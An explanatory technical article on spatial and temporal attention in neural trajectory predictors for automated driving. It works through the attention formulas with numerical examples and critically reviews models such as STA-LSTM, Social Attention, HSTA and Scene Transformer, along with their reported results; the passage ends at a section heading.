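# Spatial-temporal attention in trajectory prediction for automated driving

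## The prediction task and how attention works

In automated driving, trajectory prediction forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle about to merge or turn has to act on where these road users will be when it gets there. Most current predictors are neural networks, and most of those rely on attention. Attention is a weighted average over many pieces of information, with weights that the network computes anew for each scene. The average can run over road users and places on the road (spatial attention) or over recorded moments of past motion (temporal attention). Many models use both, which is called spatial-temporal attention.

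### The task

In a self-driving system, prediction usually comes between perception and planning. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into tracks of the surrounding road users, and planning chooses the vehicle's own path. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe how the planner uses the predicted paths to rule out any course of its own that might end in a collision, then picks a safe one from those left. Some newer systems train all these stages as one network.

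*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical input, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The driverless-taxi company Waymo released this set of over 100,000 twenty-second traffic scenes from six US cities. The data give each road user's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second, and flag moments when the sensors did not detect it. Each scene also includes the state of the traffic signals and a map of lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, with curves sampled every half metre. A predictor receives about one second of this data, called the history, and must forecast the next eight seconds, called the horizon. The road user whose path it forecasts is the target, and every other road user in the input is a neighbour.

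These tracks are cleaner than those a moving car would have, because Waymo's labelling software ran offline and used the whole recording, including frames from after the moment of prediction. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that tracks in practice are often noisy or incomplete.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, write the task as learning the distribution

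$$P\left(X^i_{t+1:t+\Delta t}\mid X^{1:n}_{t-h:t}\right)$$

which is the future of target $i$ from the present moment $t$ out to the horizon $\Delta t$, given the last $h$ steps of all $n$ road users. A map, where there is one, simply joins the conditions on the right.

The model outputs a set of $K$ paths, each with a confidence score, because the same past can lead to different futures. For example, a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. Each alternative is called a mode. A single best guess can be badly wrong. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) gives the example of a driver who is about to overtake on either the left or the right. The average of the two paths has the driver speeding up and staying in lane, which this driver will not do. The confidence scores need not be true probabilities. In Waymo's *Motion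 Prediction* challenge, a public contest on the dataset, only their ranking matters, and they do not have to sum to one.

A marginal prediction forecasts each road user separately, with a score for each path. A joint prediction forecasts several road users together as one consistent outcome with a single score. The Waymo contest just mentioned calls for marginal predictions for up to eight targets per scene, while Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge calls for up to six joint futures of two interacting road users. Ettinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that most models still produced separate futures, even though they took the neighbours' motion as input.

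### Encoder, interaction, decoder

Makansi and colleagues find that most predictors have the same three parts. A history encoder turns each road user's track into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This encoder is often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the track one time step at a time and updates a running summary called its hidden state. An interaction encoder then combines the target's vector with those of its neighbours, and a decoder turns the result into future paths.

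Decoders differ in how they represent possible futures. Deo and Trivedi's decoder assigns a probability to each of six fixed manoeuvres (keep lane, change left or change right, each with or without braking). In *Multi-Head Attention for Multi-Modal Joint Vehicle Motion Forecasting*, Mercat, Gilles and colleagues (2019) use no predefined manoeuvres, so the network learns the alternatives itself. At each future time step, it outputs a mixture of six Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distributions over positions on the road, with weights that sum to one.

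Attention belongs to the middle part, and the difficulty there is that traffic has no fixed format. There may be two neighbours or thirty, in no natural order, while an ordinary network layer expects the same number of inputs in the same slots every time. One way out, which Makansi and colleagues give as an example, is a plain average. Let $u_j$ be a vector that describes the target together with another road user $j$, and let $a_j$ be 1 when $j$ counts as a neighbour and 0 when it does not. With $N$ neighbours in all, the summary is

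$$\bar{u}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j u_j$$

This copes with any number of neighbours. But a car two lanes over then counts for exactly as much as the car ahead.

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) keeps more of the geometry. It runs one LSTM per pedestrian and lays a square grid over the area around the target. The model sums the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell, and the filled grid becomes an extra input to the target's LSTM. On five sets of pedestrian recordings, this pooling reduced the average displacement error from 0.44 to 0.27. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions reached 0.28, so nearly all of the gain came from position rather than the richer hidden states.

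Deo and Trivedi adapted the grid to motorways, with three columns, one per lane, and 13 rows of 15 feet, roughly a car length each. They also processed it with convolutional layers instead of the fully connected layer used in earlier versions. A fully connected layer treats adjacent cells as no more related than distant ones. If no car occupied a particular cell during training, the layer has not learned how to handle a car there, even if the training data included many cars in the cells on either side. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter across the whole grid, so what they learn in one place carries over to others.

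A grid has a fixed size, so it leaves out anything past its edge, and smaller cells make the input larger. *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019), which covers driving decisions rather than path forecasting, uses both a list and a grid to represent vehicles at a simulated intersection. The list contains 105 numbers (15 vehicles with seven features each), while the grid contains 7,168 (32 × 32 two-metre cells with seven features each), nearly all of which describe empty road.

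Attention assigns a weight to each agent in a list. *Social Attention* (2017) applied it to pedestrians, weighting everyone in the crowd, not just those within a set neighbourhood.

### Scores, weights and values

The attention formula now in general use comes from machine translation, where *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the words of a sentence. In trajectory prediction, road users take the place of words, and each one's token is its vector from the history encoder. The network multiplies the target's token by a learned matrix to get a query $q$, and multiplies every token in the list by two further learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query and keys determine how much each road user's value contributes to the result.

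First comes a score for each road user, the dot product of query and key (multiply the matching entries, add up the products) over the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

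The output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$. The network computes the weights $\alpha_j$ from the scene, whereas the plain average above uses fixed zeros and ones $a_j$.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d$. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. At $d=64$, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, a typical unscaled score is therefore about 8 in magnitude, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces that ratio to about 2.7. Without the division, one token can get nearly all the weight. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the output, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this effect but did not prove it.

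Usually every road user in the scene takes its turn as the target. Stack all the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as $K$ and the values as $V$, and the whole computation fits on one line:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Row $i$ of the softmax matrix holds the weights that road user $i$ gives to the others. Each row sums to one, but the columns generally do not. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, a car may give most of its weight to the lorry ahead while the lorry gives the car almost none. The matrix grows with the square of the number of road users, but this matters little because the scenes are small. Those used by Mercat and colleagues had fewer than 30 vehicles, and mostly around ten.

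The formula does not depend on the length or order of the list, which solves the format problem as long as each token carries its own position. The same formula gives temporal attention when the tokens stand for one road user's past moments. Order matters here, because braking and then accelerating is different from accelerating and then braking, so each token needs a mark of its place in time. For words, Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of sine and cosine values that differs from one position to the next. Tokens can also stand for pieces of the map. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes attention from road users to lanes and traffic signals as common practice.

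### Three cars, then two

Take a target on a motorway with one car ahead, one alongside and one behind, and suppose that their scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. Let each value be a single number, the neighbour's speed relative to the target. (Real values are vectors of dozens of numbers, with no such plain meaning.)

| Neighbour | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value (m/s) | Weight without the car ahead |
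|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −3 | – |
| Car alongside | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Car behind | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | +1 | 0.27 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each neighbour's weight is its exponential divided by that total. The output is 0.67 × (−3) + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × 1, or about −1.9 m/s. On average, weighted by attention, the neighbours are slower than the target, and a decoder could turn that into a forecast of braking.

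The standard way to remove the car ahead from the calculation is to set its score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Vaswani and colleagues use the same mask to hide later words from earlier ones. The remaining exponentials add up to 3.72, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output moves to about +0.27 m/s. The weight of the car behind triples, even though its score and speed have not changed. If the other two weights had stayed at 0.24 and 0.09, the output would have been +0.09 m/s. In a pooling grid, removing a car sets its cell to zeros and leaves the other cells unchanged.

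Because the attention weights always sum to one, no choice of scores can lower the weight on every neighbour at once. If there is only one neighbour, its weight is 1 whatever its score, even if it is a parked car 80 metres back. A network can learn to give some neighbours values close to zero, but a neighbour's value is computed from its own token and does not depend on the target's query.

The list therefore needs another token that can take the weight, either the target's own or an empty one that represents no road user. Suppose the target's token in the example has a score of 3 and a value of 0, since its speed relative to itself is zero. With the car ahead gone, the weights are 0.84 for the target itself, 0.11 for the car alongside and 0.04 for the car behind, and the output is +0.04 m/s, close to zero. A neighbour gets little weight if its score is well below the target's, and most of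 the weight if its score is well above.

Trained networks do use this. In motorway data, Mercat and colleagues found that one part of their model consistently gave the most weight to the vehicle in front, or to the target itself if there was none. Leurent and Mercat show an episode at their intersection in which the weight shifts from one approaching car to the next, then to the vehicle's own token once the last car has passed.

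### Heads and the residual connection

An average can hide differences between the values that went into it. Suppose the car ahead is 3 m/s slower than the target, the car behind is 3 m/s faster, and each gets a weight of one half. The output is zero, the same as if all three cars were moving at the same speed. Vaswani and colleagues therefore run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so one can output the −3 and another the +3. The model then joins the outputs end to end and mixes them with another learned matrix. It has eight heads of 64 numbers each for tokens of 512, which keeps the total computation close to that of one full-sized head.

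In traffic models, different attention heads tend to attend to different vehicles. In the intersection model, one head attended to vehicles from the left and the other to vehicles in front and to the right. This specialization depends partly on chance during training. In Mercat and colleagues' model, a head for the vehicle in front formed in most training runs, but in one run a head for the vehicle behind formed instead.

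The last piece is the residual connection, which adds the input of a step to its output:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\text{Attention}(x)$$

Without the residual connection, the attention step would replace the target's state with a weighted average of values. If the car ahead took 95% of the weight, the decoder would have to forecast the target's path almost entirely from another car's motion. The connection adds the attention output to the target's own state, so attention only supplies a correction. Both of the driving models above are built this way. The target's own token or the empty token is still useful, because without either one a lone neighbour would add its value at full weight. If all the weight falls on an empty token whose value is zero, the correction is zero and the target's state reaches the next stage exactly as the history encoder produced it.

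## Attention over neighbours and past moments in recurrent models

Early attention-based predictors kept the LSTM as the history encoder and added attention on top of it. STA-LSTM (spatiotemporal attention LSTM) is a good example because it weights both neighbours and past moments and has few other parts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) designed it for motorways in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using LSTMs With Spatial–Temporal Attention Mechanisms*. They mainly wanted to make predictions easier to explain, and claimed only to match the accuracy of existing models.

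STA-LSTM narrowly beat CS-LSTM, the convolutional pooling model of Deo and Trivedi, but later models have much lower errors. On the same motorway recordings, CS-LSTM has an error of 0.61 metres one second ahead, compared with 0.21 metres for the attention model proposed in *Vehicle multimodal trajectory prediction model based on spatio-temporal graph attention network* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

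### From tracks to a forecast

Lin and colleagues use Deo and Trivedi's grid of three lanes by 13 cells. Each cell is 4.6 metres long, so the grid reaches about 30 metres ahead of and behind the target. Each vehicle goes into the cell that contains its front bumper. The grid holds seven neighbours on average, so with the target, eight of the 39 cells are occupied.

One LSTM per vehicle processes the last three seconds of its track, in 15 steps of 0.2 seconds. After each step $j$ it produces a hidden state $h_j$, a list of 64 numbers. A simpler model would keep only the last of these. STA-LSTM takes a weighted average of all 15:

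$$H=\sum_{j=1}^{15}\alpha_j h_j$$

The temporal weights $\alpha_j$ come from a softmax over 15 scores, one per step. Each vehicle is now a single vector, and these vectors fill the grid. Let $G_n$ be the vector of the vehicle in cell $n$, or all zeros if the cell is empty. A second softmax, over the 39 cells, gives the spatial weights $\beta_n$, and the model adds up the cells:

$$V=\sum_{n=1}^{39}\beta_n G_n$$

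A small feedforward network turns $V$ into five positions of the target, covering the next second.

The scores are simpler than the query-key scores described above because there is no query. The model computes a cell's score from the vector in that cell, a learned row of 64 weights and the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. Positions are measured from the target's current position, so the score can reflect how far ahead a car is, as well as its speed. But the target's own state doesn't go into a neighbour's score, so a car 15 metres ahead at 20 m/s gets the same score whether the target behind it is travelling at 20 m/s or 30 m/s.

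The arrangement of the grid also matters less than in CS-LSTM, because $V$ is a sum and doesn't change if the cells swap places. The grid determines which vehicles count as neighbours and where their weights appear on a map afterwards. The model can learn about position only from the coordinates in the tracks.

The target is one of 39 cells. Because the attention step has no residual connection around it, the target's own motion reaches the forecast only through that cell's share of the weighted sum.

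### Empty cells and the size of the weights

An empty cell's vector is all zeros, so its score is zero, but it still takes part in the softmax, where its exponential is 1. Suppose the target's cell scores 5, the car ahead scores 3 and six other neighbours score 0, which leaves 31 empty cells. The exponentials are 148 for the target, 20 for the car ahead and 1 for each of the other 37 cells, about 205 in all. The target gets 72% of the weight, the car ahead 10%, the other six neighbours 3% between them and the empty cells 15%.

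The empty cells therefore act like the empty token described earlier, and they also limit how much the other weights change when a neighbour leaves the grid. If the car ahead leaves, its cell stays in the softmax with a score of 0. The target's weight rises from 72% to 80%, and the weight of each remaining neighbour rises by about a tenth. In the earlier example without empty cells, removing the car ahead tripled the weight of the car behind.

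How large a weight can get depends on the order of the two operations in the score. With $w$ for the learned row of weights, the tanh can come last or first:

$$s_n=\tanh(w\cdot G_n)\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_n=w\cdot\tanh(G_n)$$

If the tanh comes last, every score lies between −1 and 1. A cell then gets its largest possible weight when it scores 1 and the other 38 score −1:

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+38\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.16$$

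Even 16% cannot be reached in practice, because empty cells score 0 rather than −1. With seven neighbours and 31 empty cells, the maximum is about 7.5%. Lin and colleagues report an average of 72% on the target's own cell when the target is a car, which is impossible under this order.

Leaving the empty cells out of the softmax would not resolve the conflict. With eight neighbours, the ceiling would then be 48%, but the reported average for scenes with more than seven neighbours is 68%. The temporal weights also conflict with this order. If all 15 scores lay between −1 and 1, the nine earliest steps would get a combined weight of at least 17%, but Lin and colleagues describe the weights of those steps as negligible.

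If the model applies the tanh before the learned weights, those weights can make a score as large as training requires, so all of the reported figures are possible. The published weights must therefore come from a model that did not apply the tanh last.

### What each part added

Lin and colleagues trained and tested their model on NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a public set of vehicle tracks from stretches of two US motorways, US-101 and I-80. It covers 45 minutes on each road at ten frames a second, and the tracks contain some errors. The team measured prediction error as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the distances between predicted and true positions before averaging, so large misses count for more.

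STA-LSTM was compared with four other models. The simplest holds the target's current speed and direction constant. An LSTM baseline uses only the target's track. CS-LSTM adds the neighbours by pooling. SA-LSTM has the same spatial attention as STA-LSTM but no temporal attention, and uses only each vehicle's last hidden state.

| Model | Error at 0.2 s | Error at 0.6 s | Error at 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
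| Constant velocity | 0.178 | 0.603 | 1.089 |
| Target-only LSTM | 0.101 | 0.338 | 0.641 |
| CS-LSTM (pooling) | 0.103 | 0.315 | 0.567 |
| SA-LSTM (spatial attention) | 0.103 | 0.316 | 0.564 |
| STA-LSTM (both kinds) | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.562 |

The published table gives no unit, but metres seem likely because Deo and Trivedi reported 0.61 metres for CS-LSTM at one second. The ratios between models do not depend on the unit.

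At a one-second horizon, most of the improvement over constant velocity comes from the LSTM, which cuts the error by 41% without any information about neighbours. Adding neighbours and attention cuts the remaining error by 12%. Pooling achieves nearly all of that reduction, since STA-LSTM's error is only 1% below CS-LSTM's. Temporal attention accounts for 0.5%, the difference between SA-LSTM and the full model. Lin and colleagues give a single figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

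One second is also a short horizon for testing these models. At 0.2 seconds the target-only LSTM does slightly better than both CS-LSTM and SA-LSTM, because a vehicle's position that soon depends almost entirely on its current motion. STA-LSTM's advantage over the target-only model grows from 2% at 0.2 seconds to 7.5% at 0.6 and 12% at one second. The trend continues in Deo and Trivedi's results, where CS-LSTM's error is 10% below that of a target-only LSTM at one second and 30% below it at five seconds (4.37 metres against 6.27). Any benefit of choosing well among neighbours should therefore appear mainly at longer horizons, which Lin and colleagues left for future work.

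A later attempt to reproduce the result failed. Raskoti and Li (2024) reran STA-LSTM with the same data processing in *Exploring Transformer-Augmented LSTM for Temporal and Spatial Feature Learning in Trajectory Prediction*. Li also co-authored the original paper. The rerun's error at one second was 1.23 instead of 0.56, which is higher than the error from assuming constant velocity. They note the gap but don't explain it. A misprint in the original is unlikely, because the project's code repository, leilin-research's *VTP*, lists the same figures. The gap between the two runs is more than a hundred times STA-LSTM's advantage over CS-LSTM, so that advantage is weak evidence that attention improves prediction.

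Raskoti and Li also tried adding more attention. They passed the LSTM's hidden states through a transformer layer with eight heads, then placed the results in the grid. The error rose to 1.83, about 50% higher than in their own run of STA-LSTM.

### Where the weights fell

Lin and colleagues averaged the trained model's weights over many scenes. In all six 15-minute portions of the data, the latest moment got the largest temporal weight, and anything more than a second old got almost none. They conclude that the most recent motion has the most influence on the forecast. However, the last hidden state is the LSTM's running summary of all 15 steps, so the model can use a vehicle's older motion through it while giving the older steps no weight. This would also explain why SA-LSTM, which has only the last state, does almost as well.

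The target's own cell received an average of 72% of the attention weight across the 39 cells when the target was a car, and 80% when it was a truck. Lin and colleagues suggest that trucks react more slowly to their neighbours, so a truck's own motion is a better guide to where it will go. Some of this weight is due to the model's design. The target's motion reaches the forecast only through this cell, so the model has to give the cell a large share to make any reasonable prediction.

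The rest of the weight is spread over the other 38 cells. When the target is a car, about 45% of this remainder falls on the second to fourth cells ahead in its own lane. When the target is a truck, the peak is one cell further forward, in the third to fifth cells. Trucks also kept longer actual gaps. Cars followed other cars at an average of 10.5 metres, while trucks followed cars at 12.7 metres and other trucks at 14.6 metres.

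An averaged map like this mixes how often a cell contains a vehicle with how much weight that vehicle gets when it is there. For example, the cell directly in front of a car gets only 2.5% of the remainder. Few vehicles can be in that cell, because their front bumpers would have to be within 4.6 metres of the target's, which is about the length of a car. The peak may therefore mostly reflect where the vehicle ahead usually is.

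The cells behind the target get very little attention, and Lin and colleagues suggest that drivers pay much less attention to vehicles following them. The maps show most of these cells as 0%, but the printed shares add up to only about 90%, so the zeros must stand for small amounts. For trucks, the six cells behind the target in one of the adjacent lanes get 1.0% to 1.6% each, or nearly 9% in total.

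The target's own cell gets 75% of the attention when there are seven neighbours or fewer, and 68% when there are more. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbours have more influence in congestion. However, the softmax would produce a similar drop even if the model scored vehicles in the same way. Each additional neighbour fills an empty cell, and if its score is above zero, the target's share has to fall.

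### One vehicle, two lane changes

The most detailed example is vehicle 2858 on I-80, which moved one lane to the right twice. For most of the time before the first change, the neighbour with the largest weight was ahead of it in its own lane. Starting 3.8 seconds before the change, the largest weight moved to the first and then the second cell ahead in the lane to its right. Before the second change, the weight was mostly in those cells for 7.6 seconds.

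The tracks show that before the first lane change, vehicle 2846 was alongside vehicle 2858 in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 2858 slowed until 2846 was about two cells ahead, sped up to hold that distance, and then moved in behind it. The weight shifted to the cells that 2846 occupied, so in this case the model gave the most weight to the neighbour that a human observer would also have picked.

Two lane changes by one vehicle do not show how reliable the signal is, because they do not reveal how often the weight moves to the next lane when no lane change follows. Another of the paper's maps gives some idea of this by showing where the largest neighbour weight fell for vehicles in different lanes of US-101. For vehicles in the three ordinary lanes it includes, the largest weight was in an adjacent lane in roughly a fifth of cases. Unless vehicles spent a similar share of their time preparing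 to change lanes, many of those cases were false alarms.

The same map shows that, for vehicles on the ramp, the model gives more weight to the lane on their left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an intention to merge. But the counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles in each lane, and the main motorway traffic was on that side.

### Other ways to add attention to an LSTM

STA-LSTM leaves the target's state out of the neighbours' scores, although *Social Attention*, a model for pedestrians, had included it five years earlier. The earlier model uses one LSTM to follow the target's own steps and a separate one to follow each other pedestrian's position relative to the target. The query comes from the target's LSTM and the keys from the other LSTMs, so a neighbour's score depends on how the target is moving. The values also come from these other LSTMs, so the same neighbour can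 contribute differently to each target. The model has no attention over time and relies on its LSTMs to capture past motion.

Its scores have an unusual extra factor, the number of other pedestrians $m$:

$$s_j=\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}\;q\cdot k_j$$

The paper includes this factor because the number of pedestrians changes from frame to frame. It makes the weights more uneven in larger crowds, where a small difference in scores can give one person nearly all the weight. Suppose two neighbours' scores differ by 0.5 before they are multiplied by $m$. With two neighbours in the scene, the difference becomes 1, and the higher-scoring neighbour gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. With 20 neighbours, the difference becomes 10, and the ratio is about 22,000.

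On five sets of pedestrian recordings, with 3.2 seconds of history and a 4.8-second horizon, *Social Attention* had an average error of 0.30 metres and a final error of 2.59 metres. The errors were 0.37 and 3.32 metres for Social LSTM, the pooling model described earlier, and 0.39 and 3.84 metres for an LSTM without neighbours. The gain from attention is much larger than the 1% in STA-LSTM, over a much longer horizon.

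The figures are hard to compare with others, though. Social LSTM's original paper reported an average error of 0.27, lower than that of the attention model here. *Social Attention* attributes much of the difference to its inclusion of pedestrians who had only just entered the scene and so had short histories. The average and final errors also cannot cover the same forecasts. On one set, the LSTM without neighbours has a final error of 6.39 metres, which alone would make the average over 12 steps at least 0.53, but the table gives 0.40.

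The paper also shows attention weights for six scenes, and in three of them the weights look wrong. In two of these, most of the weight goes to distant pedestrians who could not have affected the target, while closer ones are ignored. In the third, three pedestrians get equal weights although one clearly matters more.

Models also differ in the order in which they apply the two kinds of attention. STA-LSTM averages each track over time into one vector before it weights the neighbours, so it cannot vary a neighbour's weight between past moments in response to the rest of the traffic. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Attentive LSTM for Vehicle-Trajectory Prediction*, first combine the information about neighbours at each past moment, then add features of the vehicle's motion and use temporal attention to weight the moments.

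Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *HSTA*, run the two side by side. One layer applies attention over all road users at each time step, and another applies it over each road user's own past. A learned gate $z$, with entries between 0 and 1, then mixes the two outputs entry by entry:

$$h=z\odot h_{\text{spatial}}+(1-z)\odot h_{\text{temporal}}$$

The mixture goes into an LSTM, so here attention comes before the recurrent network rather than after it.

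Wu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On pedestrian recordings, temporal attention alone had an average error 10.6% lower than spatial attention alone. It also did better than a version with both kinds but no gate. Adding the gate to that version improved its average error by 8.7%, so how the two were combined mattered nearly as much as the choice between them. On highD, a set of German motorway tracks filmed by drone, spatial attention alone gave the lower RMSE, but temporal attention alone gave the lower final error at longer horizons.

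Temporal attention seems to contribute much more in HSTA than the 0.5% it contributes in STA-LSTM. One likely reason is that HSTA's token for each past moment contains only the road user's displacement at that moment, whereas STA-LSTM's tokens are hidden states that already summarise everything before them. The longer horizon may also matter, as the pedestrian forecasts run to 4.8 seconds.

HSTA's reported accuracy needs more caution. Wu and colleagues report an error of 0.54 metres at five seconds on highD, about 80% below the best earlier model in their comparison. Chen and colleagues report 1.14 on the same dataset for a model published four years later, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. HSTA can draw several sample paths per target and is trained on the error of only the one closest to the true path. Scoring only the closest path in evaluation would also lower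 the reported error without making a typical path more accurate.

More attention heads do not necessarily help in these models. *Multi-Head Attention based Probabilistic Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2020) tested two, four and eight heads in an LSTM-based model, and four generally gave the smallest errors. Wu and colleagues chose eight heads for attention over time but four for the first of their two layers of attention over road users, after average accuracy fell with more heads in that layer.

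## Attention across agents, time and the road map in transformer models

The recurrent models above run an LSTM over each track and add attention to it. A transformer replaces the LSTM with a stack of layers that process the whole scene as tokens. Each layer has an attention step and a small feedforward network that processes every token separately, with residual connections. Information can then pass directly between any two moments or objects, and the model can handle lanes and traffic lights in the same way as road users. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, and a busy junction can produce thousands of tokens. Model designers have reduced the number of comparisons in several ways, usually by giving up a direct connection between some parts of the scene.

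### From a scene to tokens

*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) gives every road user one token per time step. A small network turns the road user's position, heading, velocity and size at that step, along with the time itself, into a token of 256 numbers. Position and time enter the network as sine and cosine patterns like those Vaswani and colleagues used for word order.

The token also includes the road user's type as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one, such as (1, 0, 0) for a vehicle, (0, 1, 0) for a pedestrian and (0, 0, 1) for a cyclist. One network can therefore handle all three types. The code affects the token's query, key and value, so the network can learn to weight a crosswalk differently for a pedestrian than for a car. MTR, the model Shi, Jiang and colleagues present in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement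 Refinement*, uses the same kind of code and also has a separate set of learned queries for each type in the decoder.

Three agent types are a coarse division. A child and a police officer directing traffic would both get the pedestrian code, and the token does not record a glance over the shoulder. Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) note in *Wayformer* that their own input lacks, among other things, visual cues from pedestrians and the wheel angle of vehicles.

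Scene Transformer represents the map with up to 20,000 points per scene. These points form polylines, chains of short straight segments that trace a lane or a road edge. The model splits any polyline longer than 20 points into shorter ones and turns each polyline into one token, giving at most 1,400 map tokens. A small network converts each point into a vector of 256 numbers, and the model then takes the largest value in each position across the polyline's points. Traffic lights stay in one place but change over time, so each light gets one token per time step, with a second one-hot code for its state.

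MTR pools each road user's one-second track into a single token, in the same way as it pools lanes. With 64 road users and 11 recorded moments, this gives 64 tokens instead of 704, but it leaves the encoder with no temporal attention. If a neighbour braked half a second ago, information about the braking can reach the target's token only if the pooled vector retained it, because later layers have no access to the individual moments.

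### One axis at a time

If a model keeps all 704 tokens, one for each of 64 road users at each of 11 time steps, full attention computes a score for every pair, or 704 × 704 = 495,616 scores per head. Factorised attention works along one axis at a time. In a time layer, each road user's tokens attend only to one another, which takes 64 × 11 × 11 = 7,744 scores. In an agent layer, the tokens of each time step attend only to one another, which takes 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056. The two layers together need 52,800 scores per head, about a ninth as many as full attention.

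Scene Transformer alternates the two kinds of layer. The saving is larger there because the model also holds a token for each of the 80 future steps it must fill in. With up to 128 road users and 91 steps, there are 11,648 tokens, so full attention would compute 136 million scores, while a factorised pair of layers computes 2.6 million.

The saving in running time can be much smaller, because the feedforward networks and other per-token work take the same amount of computation either way. Nayakanti and colleagues note that this work tends to make up most of the computation when the number of tokens is well below 12 times the count of numbers in each token. For tokens of 256 numbers the threshold is 3,072, so a model with 704 tokens gains little from factorising, while one with 11,648 gains a lot. In timings by Ngiam and colleagues, going from 32 to 128 road users raised the time per scene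 from 52 to 175 milliseconds, slightly less than in proportion, even though the agent layers compute 16 times as many scores.

Full attention also cannot distinguish between different road users' blank future tokens. Each blank token contains only its time and a flag that marks it as hidden, so two cars have identical blank tokens for the same future moment. Under full attention, these tokens have identical queries and use the same keys and values, so their outputs are identical and the model would forecast the same position for both cars. A time layer avoids this because each blank token attends only to its own road user's track.

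When Ngiam and colleagues replaced each factorised pair with one full layer, the average error on Argoverse, another public driving dataset, rose from 0.609 to 0.639. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the blank tokens, especially as Argoverse scores only one road user per scene. Nayakanti and colleagues, whose model has no blank future tokens, were surprised to find that factorising also improved accuracy in two of their three designs.

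### What factorising leaves out

In a factorised model, car A's token for the present cannot attend directly to car B's token from a second ago. The information has to take two steps. B's present token first collects from B's past in a time layer, and A's present token then collects from B's present token in an agent layer. Leaving aside the residual connections and feedforward networks, B's state at an earlier moment $s$ reaches A with the weight

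$$w_{A\leftarrow B}(s)=\beta_{AB}\;\alpha_B(s)$$

where $\beta_{AB}$ is the weight A gives B in the present, and $\alpha_B(s)$ is the weight B's present token gives its own state at $s$. The second factor does not depend on A.

For example, suppose B braked hard a second ago and has since returned to a steady speed. A is following B, while C is coming the other way. If B's present token gives the braking moment a weight of 10% and A gives B's present token 50%, the braking reaches A with a weight of 5%. A larger $\alpha_B(s)$ would pass more of the braking to A, but also to C. With full attention, A could give the braking moment a weight of 30% while C gives it none.

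Several heads and layers reduce this problem, since one head can carry B's recent braking and another its current speed. A's token from a second ago can also attend to B's token from the same moment, and A's present token can then attend to its own past. This second route requires A to have been in view a second ago, while the first requires B to be in view now, because models such as Scene Transformer give zero weight to tokens with no data. If A has just appeared from a side street and B has just passed behind a lorry, an encoder that holds only recorded moments can use neither route, and the information has to come through a third road user.

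Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *STF*, argue that processing space and time separately misses interactions across time. They connect each road user to nearby ones in the same frame and in the previous and next frames. Their dataset has two frames per second, so a single layer can link A's current state to B's state half a second earlier. Adding their attention block to an existing model, GRIP++, reduced the weighted error at three seconds from 4.03 to 1.71 but slightly increased the error at half a second. Because the block also adds attention and extra layers, the comparison does not show how much the cross-time connections contributed. Han and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that separate processing ignores interactions across time, since alternating spatial and temporal layers can carry them indirectly.

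### Attention to the map

Scene Transformer uses cross-attention between road users and the map. The road users' tokens supply the queries, and the map tokens supply the keys and values, so a car's token can collect information about its own lane and the lanes it could turn into.

Factorising attention across time and agents does not reduce the computation needed for attention to the map. Each of the 11,648 road-user tokens can attend to up to 1,400 map tokens, which makes about 16 million scores per layer, six times as many as in a factorised pair of time and agent layers.

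Information also flows in only one direction. A map token doesn't change after its points are pooled, so it contains nothing about the next lane or the cars queueing in its own lane. To detect a blocked lane, the model has to combine the positions of the cars and the lane inside the target's token.

Many later models have adopted QCNet's encoder. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes how its map tokens first attend to one another, so that a lane's token can include information about its surroundings. The road users' tokens then attend to their own past, to the map and to one another, in that order, and the model runs these three steps twice. The map tokens do not attend to the road users' tokens.

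### Early, late and hierarchical fusion

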